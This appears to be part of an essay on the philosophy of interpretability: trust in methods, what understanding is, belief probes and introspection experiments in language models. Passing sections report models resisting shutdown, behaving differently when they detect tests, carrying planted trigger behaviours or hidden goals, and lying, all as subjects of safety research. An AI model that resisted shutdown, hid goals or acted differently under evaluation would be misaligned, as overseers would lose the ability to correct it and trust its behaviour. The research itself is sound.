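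The last row gives the best reason to choose the ambitious programme, but its entries are judgements rather than measurements. Most of the programme's results so far come from small, controlled settings where deception is barely a concern.

The survey also discusses when mechanistic understanding is necessary, and its clearest case is showing that a model lacks some capability or hidden intention. Behavioural tests can only show that a model has one. If a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, testers who never think of the phrase will never see the behaviour. In principle, someone who understood the whole network could rule out such a trigger.

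In practice, researchers have to understand a network nearly completely before they can prove that it lacks a particular mechanism. If they have examined 30% of its computations and found no mechanism for deception, there could still be one in the other 70%. Nobody has come close to understanding a large model this completely.

Researchers have used a model's activations to detect planted secret behaviours that ordinary tests missed. Barez and colleagues cite this as evidence that looking inside a model is useful. But researchers can detect such a behaviour without understanding the mechanism that produces it, so this success also supports the pragmatic programme. The survey leaves open whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if they could guarantee safety in another way.

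### Cases that nobody has tested

Researchers use a proxy task to stand in for cases they haven't seen. The main objection to the pragmatic programme is that researchers can't trust a method on those cases without some understanding of why it worked on the proxy.

Statistics can justify some trust without any such grasp. If a method fails on a proportion $p$ of cases, the chance that it succeeds on $n$ randomly chosen cases in a row is

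$$(1-p)^n$$

If a method fails 1% of the time, the probability of 300 successes in a row is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. Someone who has seen 300 successes in a row can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, even if she doesn't understand how the method works. But the calculation assumes that future cases come from the same population as the ones she tested, so she can't use it to predict what will happen with a new model, or one that behaves differently when it detects a test.

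The shutdown study is a small example. The clearer instruction worked every time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown when the research group Palisade tried it on them. Google DeepMind suggests that models trained specifically for coding may treat the shutdown script as a puzzle to solve. If so, the original explanation was right that Gemini was confused, and the fix worked for that reason. A clearer instruction would not address resistance that has a different cause.

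Even the 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to be interpreted in light of what the steering vector did. Subtracting the vector might have made the model less aware of being tested and so revealed how it behaves otherwise. Or the vector might have contained something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind mentions the second possibility but doubts that it happened. The 8% is closer to the truth than the 0% on the first interpretation, but the 0% could be closer on the second. A higher rate isn't better in itself, so we can't choose between the interpretations by checking which method produced the higher rate.

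The usual reply is that medicine and engineering rely on things that work long before anyone knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers found out how it relieves pain, and engineers built steam engines before there was a science of thermodynamics. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote discusses a version of this reply for medical AI, known as reliabilism. On this view, doctors should judge a model by the same kind of evidence they use for other treatments, so they would need a good trial but not an explanation.

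This is a strong reply to anyone who demands a full explanation before using anything. But the history of medicine also illustrates the objection. In the eighteenth century the British navy learned to prevent scurvy with lemon juice, without knowing about vitamin C. In the nineteenth it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin. The change seemed harmless to people who thought the acid prevented scurvy, since both fruits are sour. Shorter voyages on faster ships hid the mistake for a while, but scurvy broke out on the navy's Arctic expedition of 1875.

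The sailors' treatment was reliable as long as nothing important changed, but nobody knew which changes would matter. The same applies to AI, where developers replace their models far more often than the navy changed the fruit it gave sailors. Grote himself thinks opacity matters in medical AI partly because it can undermine generalisability, which is how well a model works outside the setting where it was tested.

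Repeating tests on each new model works well when failures are easy to see, but badly for deception, where a team may have no independent way to find out which answers were lies. Partial knowledge helps in such cases. The navy could have avoided its mistake without modern biochemistry if it had known that something in lemons other than the acid prevents scurvy. So the objection shows that researchers need to know something about why a method works, though much less than Gao hopes to find out.

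### An oracle that explains nothing

The idea that success is all that matters has a longer history in science. Instrumentalists hold that the purpose of a scientific theory is to predict the results of experiments. In *Opening Paragraphs*, an extract from his 1997 book, Deutsch asks readers to imagine an oracle that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. According to instrumentalists, with such an oracle we would have no further use for scientific theories, except as entertainment.

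Deutsch thinks we would need explanations as much as before even if we had an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* (2019) retells his argument that the oracle could tell engineers that a design would fail, but not why or how to improve it. The engineers would also have to decide which experiments to ask about. In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch points out that the physical world is already such an oracle, since it reveals the result of any experiment we can carry out. He concludes that even perfect prediction is "simply no substitute for explanation".

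Anyone with a copy of a neural network can already predict its outputs perfectly by running it, yet people still want explanations of networks. So perfect prediction can't be the only purpose of interpretability.

The pragmatic programme can accept this, because its tasks include changing models as well as predicting them. An instrumentalist might add that the oracle could help with changes too, if engineers asked it about every possible one. Twenty yes-or-no choices give about a million designs, which would take 12 days to check at one question per second. Sixty choices would take over 30 billion years. Someone who knows why the first design failed can ignore most of these designs.

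On this argument, explanations are valuable because they make people better at a task, and Krishnan and Google DeepMind would say the same. Deutsch also says that physicists like him study theories because they want to understand the world, but his oracle example can't show that instrumentalists should want this too.

### Whether understanding has gone away

The pragmatic view escapes the dependence argument in some cases, because that argument is about making AI explainable, and a team that only wants a better safety test isn't trying to do that. Google DeepMind says the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the model's internals for control and wasn't interpretability. A team with this kind of aim needs to know whether its method works, and perhaps a little about why, but it doesn't need a view of what understanding is.

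Other projects in the same programme have kept understanding as their goal. One project's North Star is to understand what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. The researchers found that the trained model differed from the original mainly at certain points, such as the start of a sentence beginning with "Wait", where it reconsiders. The original model could reconsider quite well if someone wrote "Wait" for it. They guessed that training had mostly taught the model when to reconsider. To test this, they let the original model write the reasoning and used the trained one only to decide when to reconsider, which recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

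This is a good experiment, but the combined model's performance mattered only as a sign that the researchers had understood something, since the trained model was already available and worked better.

The tests in such projects require researchers to predict what a model will do, change it, or discover something about it, which are all abilities of the kind that Speith and colleagues list. Using these tests does not commit the programme to an ability account of understanding, because Google DeepMind describes a successful prediction as "evidence your understanding is real", which is compatible with other accounts. Strevens, who thinks that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, could also treat success on these tests as evidence of understanding. The programme can therefore use them as its standard of understanding without deciding what understanding is.

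A pragmatist who judges explanations by success at a task would have to decide what understanding is if two teams did equally well on every test. In one experiment that Google DeepMind admires, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other teams to discover it. The teams' data included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever document search. Suppose that one team finds the goal by searching the documents, and another by tracing how the goal affects the model's decisions. If the pragmatist prefers the second method, she can say that it is more likely to work when there are no documents to search, and she can test this. She can keep adding tests as long as she can think of situations where the teams might perform differently. If they still tie and she insists that the second team understands the model better, she is relying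 on a standard that her tasks don't provide. If she says instead that the second team has nothing left to be better at, she has accepted that understanding is a kind of ability.

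## What a network's mechanisms show about its own understanding

Someone who searches a model for a hidden goal is trying to understand the model. The tools used in that search can also help with the separate question of whether the model itself understands anything.

Sceptics say a language model only matches surface statistics. Developers train it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and a much simpler program can do that by counting. A program that has counted how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a" can finish the sentence sensibly without understanding what a pet is. Sceptics think ChatGPT and Claude do much the same on a far larger scale.

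An example from the philosopher Ned Block shows why good answers don't refute the sceptics. In 1981 he imagined a machine whose programmers had written down every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own, because it only looks things up.

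Nobody could build a machine that holds a long conversation by looking up every reply in a table. If a person had 1,000 sensible things to type at each of 20 turns, the table would need $1000^{20} = 10^{60}$ entries, and the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms. A real system that converses well for that long must be doing more than retrieving stored lines. But it could be using a large collection of simple tricks, and language models also store some passages from their training data word for word. A model's answers may not show how it produced them, so it makes sense to examine its internal mechanisms.

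### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that what researchers have found inside these models makes the sceptical view increasingly hard to defend. They start from an idea with wide support in philosophy, that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. They then describe three tiers of understanding and match each with a kind of internal structure:

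| Tier | What the model connects | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | different appearances of one thing or property | a feature |
| State-of-the-world | one feature with another, in line with the facts | learned links between features, or a record that changes as the facts change |
| Principled | many separate facts, through a rule that covers them all | a compact circuit that carries out the rule |

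The best-known example of a concept in a network is the Golden Gate Bridge. A model predicts text better if it treats "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the colored bridge in SF" as the same thing, since similar words are likely to follow both. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages and for pictures of it. The feature reached its highest values only when the bridge itself was present, which suggests it represents that particular bridge rather than bridges or landmarks in general.

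The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude began to steer every conversation towards the bridge. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it had none, but now it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described the orange colour, the towers and the cables.

This shows that the feature affects what the model writes and isn't just a by-product. It is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because the model never reaches such values in normal use. Some features are surprisingly general. Beckmann and Queloz describe one from 2025 that is active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, for the colon in ":)", and for lines of code that draw eyes.

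### Tracking a game from a list of moves

Once a model has features, it can store facts as links between them. In a simplified picture, one large weight connects the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to the feature for being in San Francisco, so activity in the first raises activity in the second. Links like this stay fixed after training. Tracking facts that change is harder, and the clearest evidence that a model can do it comes from the board game Othello.

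In Othello, players take turns placing discs, which are black on one side and white on the other, on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A disc that White placed three moves ago may now be black, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves. In one test, they left every game that began with a particular opening move, about a quarter of the possible games, out of the training data, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

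They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes for "black" and "white" made many errors, while more complicated probes got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong. It was still uncertain whether the model represented the board, because a complicated probe may compute the position instead of reading it from the model. Beckmann and Queloz compare this with a climate model that produces jet streams without containing any variable for them. An expert could detect the jet streams in the simulation, but nobody would say the climate model understands them.

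The doubt became less serious later that year, when Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes that could detect almost perfectly whether a disc belonged to the player about to move. (A black disc belongs to that player only on Black's turns.) Both teams also changed the model's internal record of a square, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using that record to choose moves. In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found very similar records in larger and more recent models.

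Othello is far simpler than the world. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, and the list of moves determines the position. Most text leaves out nearly everything about the situation it describes, so a model that can reconstruct an Othello board may be unable to track a war from news reports.

### From memorised sums to a rule

The clearest evidence for the highest tier comes from an even simpler task. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which wraps around to 126 − 113 = 13. They trained it on only some of the 12,769 possible sums and did not give it the rule.

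At first the network memorised the sums in its training data. It soon got all of them right but did badly on others, rather like a version of Block's machine with an incomplete table. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%, a change researchers call grokking. This happened only when training included a penalty on large weights, which worked against storing so many separate sums.

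The method the network learned is easier to follow on a twelve-hour clock. Each hour is 30° of a circle, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, so the answer is 2. No separate step is needed to subtract 12, because a full turn returns to the same point on the circle.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which it combines with formulas from school trigonometry:

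$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\,\cos b - \sin a\,\sin b$$

For 270° and 150°, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours are close behind with 0.87. To separate them, the network repeats the calculation on circles that turn faster and adds up the scores. On a circle that turns three times as fast, each hour is 90°:

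| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 90° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.50 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| 11 or 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.00 | −0.87 |
| 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

On the fast circle alone, 2 would tie with 6 and 10, but it has a clear lead when both circles are used. The real network used five different speeds.

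Nanda and colleagues also disabled parts of the network at different points in training. They found that the general method had formed before accuracy on new sums peaked, while memorised sums were still interfering. Testing only the network's answers would not have revealed this. After training, though, testing it on new sums was enough to show that it no longer relied on memory, and looking inside mainly revealed what it did instead.

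### A shared workspace

The bridge feature, the Othello board and the clock method could each be a separate device with one purpose. People who understand something can usually use it in many ways. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported that language models have a small set of representations they can use this flexibly.

According to global workspace theory, an idea from neuroscience, people can describe information and reason about it when it enters a shared space that many parts of the brain can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of someone whose brain adjusts their posture as they read, without their noticing. By contrast, people can describe and reason about a plan to go shopping.

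To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers developed a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in activation space that tends to make the model produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. It is based on this average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in a text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change to the earlier activations affects the later ones. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts removes effects that depend on a particular context.

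The method is designed to find words that the model is ready to produce, but it also revealed steps in the model's reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appeared in Claude's middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a test of 50 two-step questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed to match the swap 70% of the time.

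The same swap could change the answers to different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most of the failures involved concepts that had barely shown up before the swap. The lens only finds concepts with one-token names, which may explain some of these failures.

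Much of what Claude does bypasses the workspace. In one experiment, researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In a broader test, the researchers suppressed the strongest contents of the workspace, whatever they were. Claude could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but under the heaviest suppression its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero.

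Anthropic was studying its own models, so outside checks matter. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings on a model with public weights. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark in research on consciousness. They also list ways Claude differs from people, including that it has no body and no lasting memory of past events. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

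### Why a yes or no is hard to give

Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, with good methods alongside crude shortcuts. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at around 92, while others compute the last digit, 5, and the last two digits, 95. Othello-GPT keeps a record of the board, but it also has neurons that track how late in the game it is and favour moves that are common at that stage. Near the end of a game, it seems to rely less on the record.

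Tricks can also outweigh a good method. In 2025, researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of syllogisms. Yet models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if it concluded that some apples are institutions than if it concluded that all apples are fruits. Suppose the logical circuit adds 3 points for accepting either argument, and another mechanism, which responds to plausibility, adds 4 points for the sensible argument and subtracts 4 for the absurd one. The totals are 7 and −1, so the model accepts the sensible argument and rejects the absurd one, even though the logical circuit worked properly both times.

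Someone who looks for a correct internal method will probably say that this model understands syllogisms, while someone who looks for reliable performance will say it doesn't. People are also more likely to accept an argument if they believe its conclusion, so this mistake alone doesn't rule out understanding. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from language models because they can notice a shortcut and override it, and try to explain many things with a few principles. Language models seem to lack any central control that would do this.

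Asking whether a model understands a particular task, and through which mechanisms, is therefore more informative than asking whether it understands in general. Researchers may be able to separate some of these mechanisms. When Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed weights that matter for only a few inputs, the model became worse at reciting passages and answering questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically.

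A high test score can also show that a model finds the right answers to new problems without showing how it finds them. In December 2024, for instance, a preview version of OpenAI's model o3 used a great deal of computing power to score 87.5% on the original ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to work out each new rule from a few examples. Beckmann and Queloz report that language models struggle with ARC, which is too pessimistic about the original puzzles.

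### Whether the features mean anything

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions the bridge might not represent the bridge, because any system that learns to predict a complicated process will contain quantities that vary with parts of that process. The usual reply is that a representation must also help cause the relevant behaviour and explain why the system succeeds. The Othello and France experiments are better evidence of such a representation than the amplified bridge feature, because the altered models produced answers that would have been right for a different board or country.

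Some philosophers add that it must be possible to apply a concept wrongly. Claude described itself as a bridge when its bridge feature was amplified, but that shows a misapplied concept only if the feature is supposed to represent the bridge. One proposal is that training gives features functions, much as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood. On this view, the feature's function is to represent the bridge because training kept it for doing so.

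It is unclear whether the feature represents the bridge or only the way people write about it. Williams and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent one thing instead of another. Possible answers include the state's relation to inputs and its effect on behaviour. In a model trained only on text, both descriptions of the feature may fit every experiment, because all the model's information about the bridge comes from writing.

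A broader objection is that meaning requires contact with the world. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages so well that it can impersonate one of the people. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never encountered sticks or bears.

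This has proved a poor prediction about language models, since current ones give usable advice about many things they have never encountered. It is harder to dismiss as an argument about meaning, because its defenders can say that the advice means something only to the person who reads it.

One answer is that contact with the world can be indirect. Someone who has never seen a bear can talk about bears because they learned the word from people who have, and language models also learn from people's words. Many models also take images as input. Some philosophers answer instead that grasping a concept mainly involves mastering its connections with other concepts, such as those between "bachelor", "man" and "unmarried", which a system could do without any senses. Swapping France for China can't show which view is right, because the result is compatible with all of them.

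### Searle's room

John Searle's objection, from 1980, goes further than Block's. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book for answering questions in Chinese, a language he didn't know. People outside pass him questions, and he passes back excellent answers by following the rules, without understanding a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer also only follows rules, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

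Someone with enough patience could do the same with the modular addition network, using its weights to work from the codes for 55 and 71 to the code for 13 without realising that the task was addition. The network's method is much better than a table, but this doesn't affect Searle's argument, which applies to every program. Evidence about mechanisms can therefore show that a network isn't like Block's machine, but it can't answer Searle.

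The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he was the entire system, and still not understand Chinese. His critics may say that his head would then contain a second system that understood Chinese, even though he didn't. It is hard to think of an experiment that would change either side's mind. Similarly, Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of something is nothing more than having that information enter the workspace, whereas Searle would consider a workspace in a computer just more rule-following.

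### What comes from experiment and what from theory

Beckmann and Queloz hold that the findings make the sceptical view untenable only once researchers interpret them using a theory of understanding. This seems too strong. Whether Othello-GPT relies only on statistics about move sequences is a question about its mechanism, and researchers answered it through experiments without any such theory.

Their claim is much more plausible for the positive verdict that a network does understand something. For modular addition, that verdict depends on three steps:

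1. The network adds by combining angles, and its method works for sums it has never seen. This comes from experiment.
2. Understanding a subject means grasping the connections within it. This comes from philosophy.
3. A network that uses one compact method for all the sums has grasped how they are connected. This links the experiment to the theory, and people can dispute it even if they accept the other two steps.

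Beckmann and Queloz support the last step by checking the network's method against conditions philosophers have proposed for understanding. The method relies on true facts about geometry, unifies and compresses many separate sums, and handles new cases.

Some accounts of understanding require more. On Alison Hills's account, someone who understands why 55 + 71 = 13 on this clock can explain it, but the network can only output a number. The network only partly passes Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's what-if test, since it can show what would happen if one of the numbers were different, but not if the clock had 114 hours. Claude does much better on both accounts because it can explain clock arithmetic and use a clock of any size. But researchers know far less about how Claude does this than about how the small network adds.

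The three tiers also make it easier to conclude that a model understands. Beckmann and Queloz tie each tier to a kind of internal structure, so anyone who accepts their scheme and finds that structure in a model has found that tier of understanding. They conclude only that language models have structures "functionally analogous" to core aspects of human understanding. Searle could accept that conclusion and still deny that the models understand anything.

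The theory of understanding also determines which discoveries would count against the verdict. If researchers found that Othello-GPT didn't use its record of the board to choose moves, Beckmann and Queloz would have to withdraw their claim about that model, but no finding about its activations would force Searle to withdraw his.

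## How experiments and definitions of belief and introspection have changed each other

Philosophers also disagree about what belief and introspection are, and Searle would deny that running a program is enough for either. Researchers have tested language models for both anyway, and philosophers have responded with criticisms, new criteria and experiments of their own. Williams and colleagues present these two exchanges as evidence that interpretability needs philosophy. The exchanges also suggest what might happen if researchers studied understanding in the same way.

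### Reading beliefs from activations

Researchers look for beliefs inside models partly to catch lies. Someone who says something false may be joking, writing fiction or mistaken. On the usual philosophical definition, a liar asserts something she doesn't believe, so a lie detector that works from a model's internals has to find what the model believes and compare it with what the model writes.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell gave language models true and false statements on six topics, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They then trained a small network, called a probe, to tell the true statements from the false ones using only the model's activations, and tested it on a topic left out of its training. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probe was right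 71% of the time, compared with 53% for asking the model directly.

Burns and colleagues (2023) wanted a probe that people could train without knowing which statements were true. They paired each statement with its negation and trained the probe to give the two sentences probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that make this quantity small:

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The right-hand term penalises indecision. A probe that gives 0.5 to both sentences gets 0.25, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 gets 0.0001. The formula never uses the right answers, but the probes were often over 80% accurate and tended to be slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Accuracy was only 62.1% on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

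Both studies showed that a model's activations contain information about whether a statement is true. But a probe can do well by detecting anything that usually accompanies truth in the test statements, and neither study ruled this out.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, checked by adding the word "not". They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta, and got between 69% and 97% of statements right on topics left out of training. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover probes on three layers of the model:

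| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after extra training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would get around 50% right. A probe that ignored "not" would get roughly 18% of the negated facts right, since it would be wrong wherever it had been right about the original. The real probes scored between these two figures. The extra training included the original version of every test statement, as well as negated statements about the other topic, but it didn't help much.

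Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt the method that needs no labels. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. In the model's last layer, the probe gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. It had met the demands of the formula almost perfectly by learning which sentence in each pair contained "not". (They used simpler pairs than Burns and colleagues, who had worked with things like film reviews, so this result doesn't overturn the original figures.)

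They also argue that a probe could pass every test of consistency without detecting truth. For example, it might detect whether a statement is true and commonly believed. The opposite is "false or not commonly believed", and the two probabilities always add up to 1. Labelled examples can't fully solve the problem, because people can only label statements whose answer is clear, and most of those are commonly believed.

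Even a probe that detected truth perfectly might not be detecting the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can make excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says, but those predictions are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own mistaken ones. A pattern of activations therefore counts as the model's belief only if the model itself uses it, a condition they take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding.

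The experiments showed that these particular probes had not found a general representation of truth, but they didn't show that models have no beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann reject attempts to rule beliefs out in advance. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan had argued that a model that only predicts which words come next doesn't literally know things, just as Wikipedia doesn't literally know that Burundi is south of Rwanda, though it contains that fact. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that an investor may care only about profit and still need accurate beliefs about companies to make one. Keeping track of what is true could help a model predict text in the same way, and whether any model does so is largely a matter for experiment.

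### Belief by degrees

Marks and Tegmark (2024) addressed both criticisms. They built new datasets for the failure on negations, and intervened on the model to check that what their probes had found helps cause its outputs.

The early probes' trouble with "not" came at least partly from the probes themselves and their training data. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a linear probe that was trained on plain and negated statements about one topic and then worked on other topics, both for those two kinds of statement and for kinds it had never seen. Some evidence also suggests that activations linked to truth affect what a model writes. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* reports that another team strengthened activations associated with truthful answers and nearly doubled a model's accuracy on a test of truthfulness, to 65%.

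Herrmann and Levinstein then replaced the single condition of use with four criteria, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). Roughly speaking, a belief-like representation should:

- be accurate about things the model is in a position to know (accuracy)
- fit together logically, for instance by not treating a statement and its negation as both true (coherence)
- work in the same way across different subjects (uniformity)
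- play a part in producing the model's behaviour (use)

A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. The better it meets them, they write, "the more helpful it is to think of the representation as belief-like".

Azaria and Mitchell had measured accuracy, and Burns and colleagues had trained their probe for one kind of coherence. Both groups had been tempted to treat a good result as a sign of what the model believes or knows. With four criteria, a good result on one is now a reason to test the others. But there is no rule for weighing the criteria against each other. If one representation is very accurate but hardly used, and another is used constantly but often wrong, people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about which is more like a belief.

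Some people will object to the word "belief" however the measurements turn out. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker tries to placate her audience by offering "belief-like representation", then "risk representations", then "pseudo-probability representations". Someone then objects to "representation" because it might imply intent.

Researchers are still revising the probes. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and propose a probe that sorts statements into more than two classes. A clearer idea of belief has not yet produced a much better lie detector. When Anthropic compared methods in 2025, asking a model whether its own statements were truthful ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful statement 82%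 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best method, which scored 88%, also relied on asking a model, but one with extra training in honesty.

### What a model can find out about itself

Levinstein and Herrmann had doubted that asking a model about its beliefs would help, because the model only needs to give a reasonable answer that fits its training, which it can do without consulting anything inside itself. The first tests of self-knowledge in language models, in 2022, measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate, so they couldn't show whether the model had consulted anything inside itself. A model might, for example, be right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. But a model can also report correctly that it is bad at multiplying long numbers just because its training data contained articles about the weaknesses of language models.

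Philosophers distinguish this sort of inference from privileged access, a way of knowing about oneself that isn't available to anyone else. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out that models have a lot of general information about systems like themselves, and suggested tests that would control for it.

Long then worked with Binder and colleagues (2025) on a test of this kind. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained on examples of that behaviour. General facts about language models can't easily explain this advantage, since the second model could know them too.

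The experiment did not show how the first model did it. The model might have worked through each case and reported the result, as a person can predict what she would order by imagining the menu. That would give it an advantage over the second model even without access to its own internal states. Other researchers then showed that some smaller models fail to introspect on their own knowledge of language, and argued over how strictly to define introspection.

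Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, also in 2025, avoided the problem of unknown internal states by putting a known one into the model. For a concept such as bread, he compared the model's activations for text about bread with its activations for neutral text, and added the difference $v$ to its activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject a "thought" on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He counted an answer as introspection if the model claimed to detect a thought and named the right concept. The model sometimes succeeded, and it could not have learned the answer from the prompt.

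His test still combined detecting an injection with naming the injected concept. Adding the direction for bread also makes a model more likely to write about bread, so a model that detects something wrong might name the right concept only for that reason.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated the two. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen and Llama. Success depended heavily on the layer where they injected the concept:

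| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Detected an injection | 4–54% | 4–32% |
| Named the right concept | 1–14% | 1–13% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

(No false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the lowest detection rates mean little. A rate of 54% is far above that.)

Qwen named a specific but wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those answers were "apple". The models' wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things, not words related to what the researchers had injected. One would expect related guesses if the models had some idea of what it was.

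In another experiment, the researchers edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have replied "Bread." instead of "Ok." before the question. This raised the rate of correct naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and the rate of detection by at most 11. When they stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, it detected injections about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Consistent with this, Qwen's wrong guesses usually came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

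Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect an anomaly without knowing its content. They compare this with an influential 1977 account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people may notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was. The experiment on language models has therefore given psychologists a working example of how introspection could work this way, though it can't show that people's minds do.

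The evidence that the models notice anything is good, but some of the apparent detections seem to come from a tendency to say yes to strange questions. When a concept was injected at a layer where detection worked well, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It agreed more often when asked about injected thoughts.

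Lederman and Mahowald have also lost confidence in one of their earlier conclusions. They had argued that the models have direct access to their own states, because at some layers an injected model reported a thought in itself much more often than it reported one in another model. But the prompt about the other model was longer. When the researchers asked the model about itself in an equally long prompt, the rate dropped to a level similar to that for the other model. With a short prompt about the other model, the gap shrank but often remained. This experiment therefore doesn't settle Long's question of whether a model has access to its own states or only infers them.

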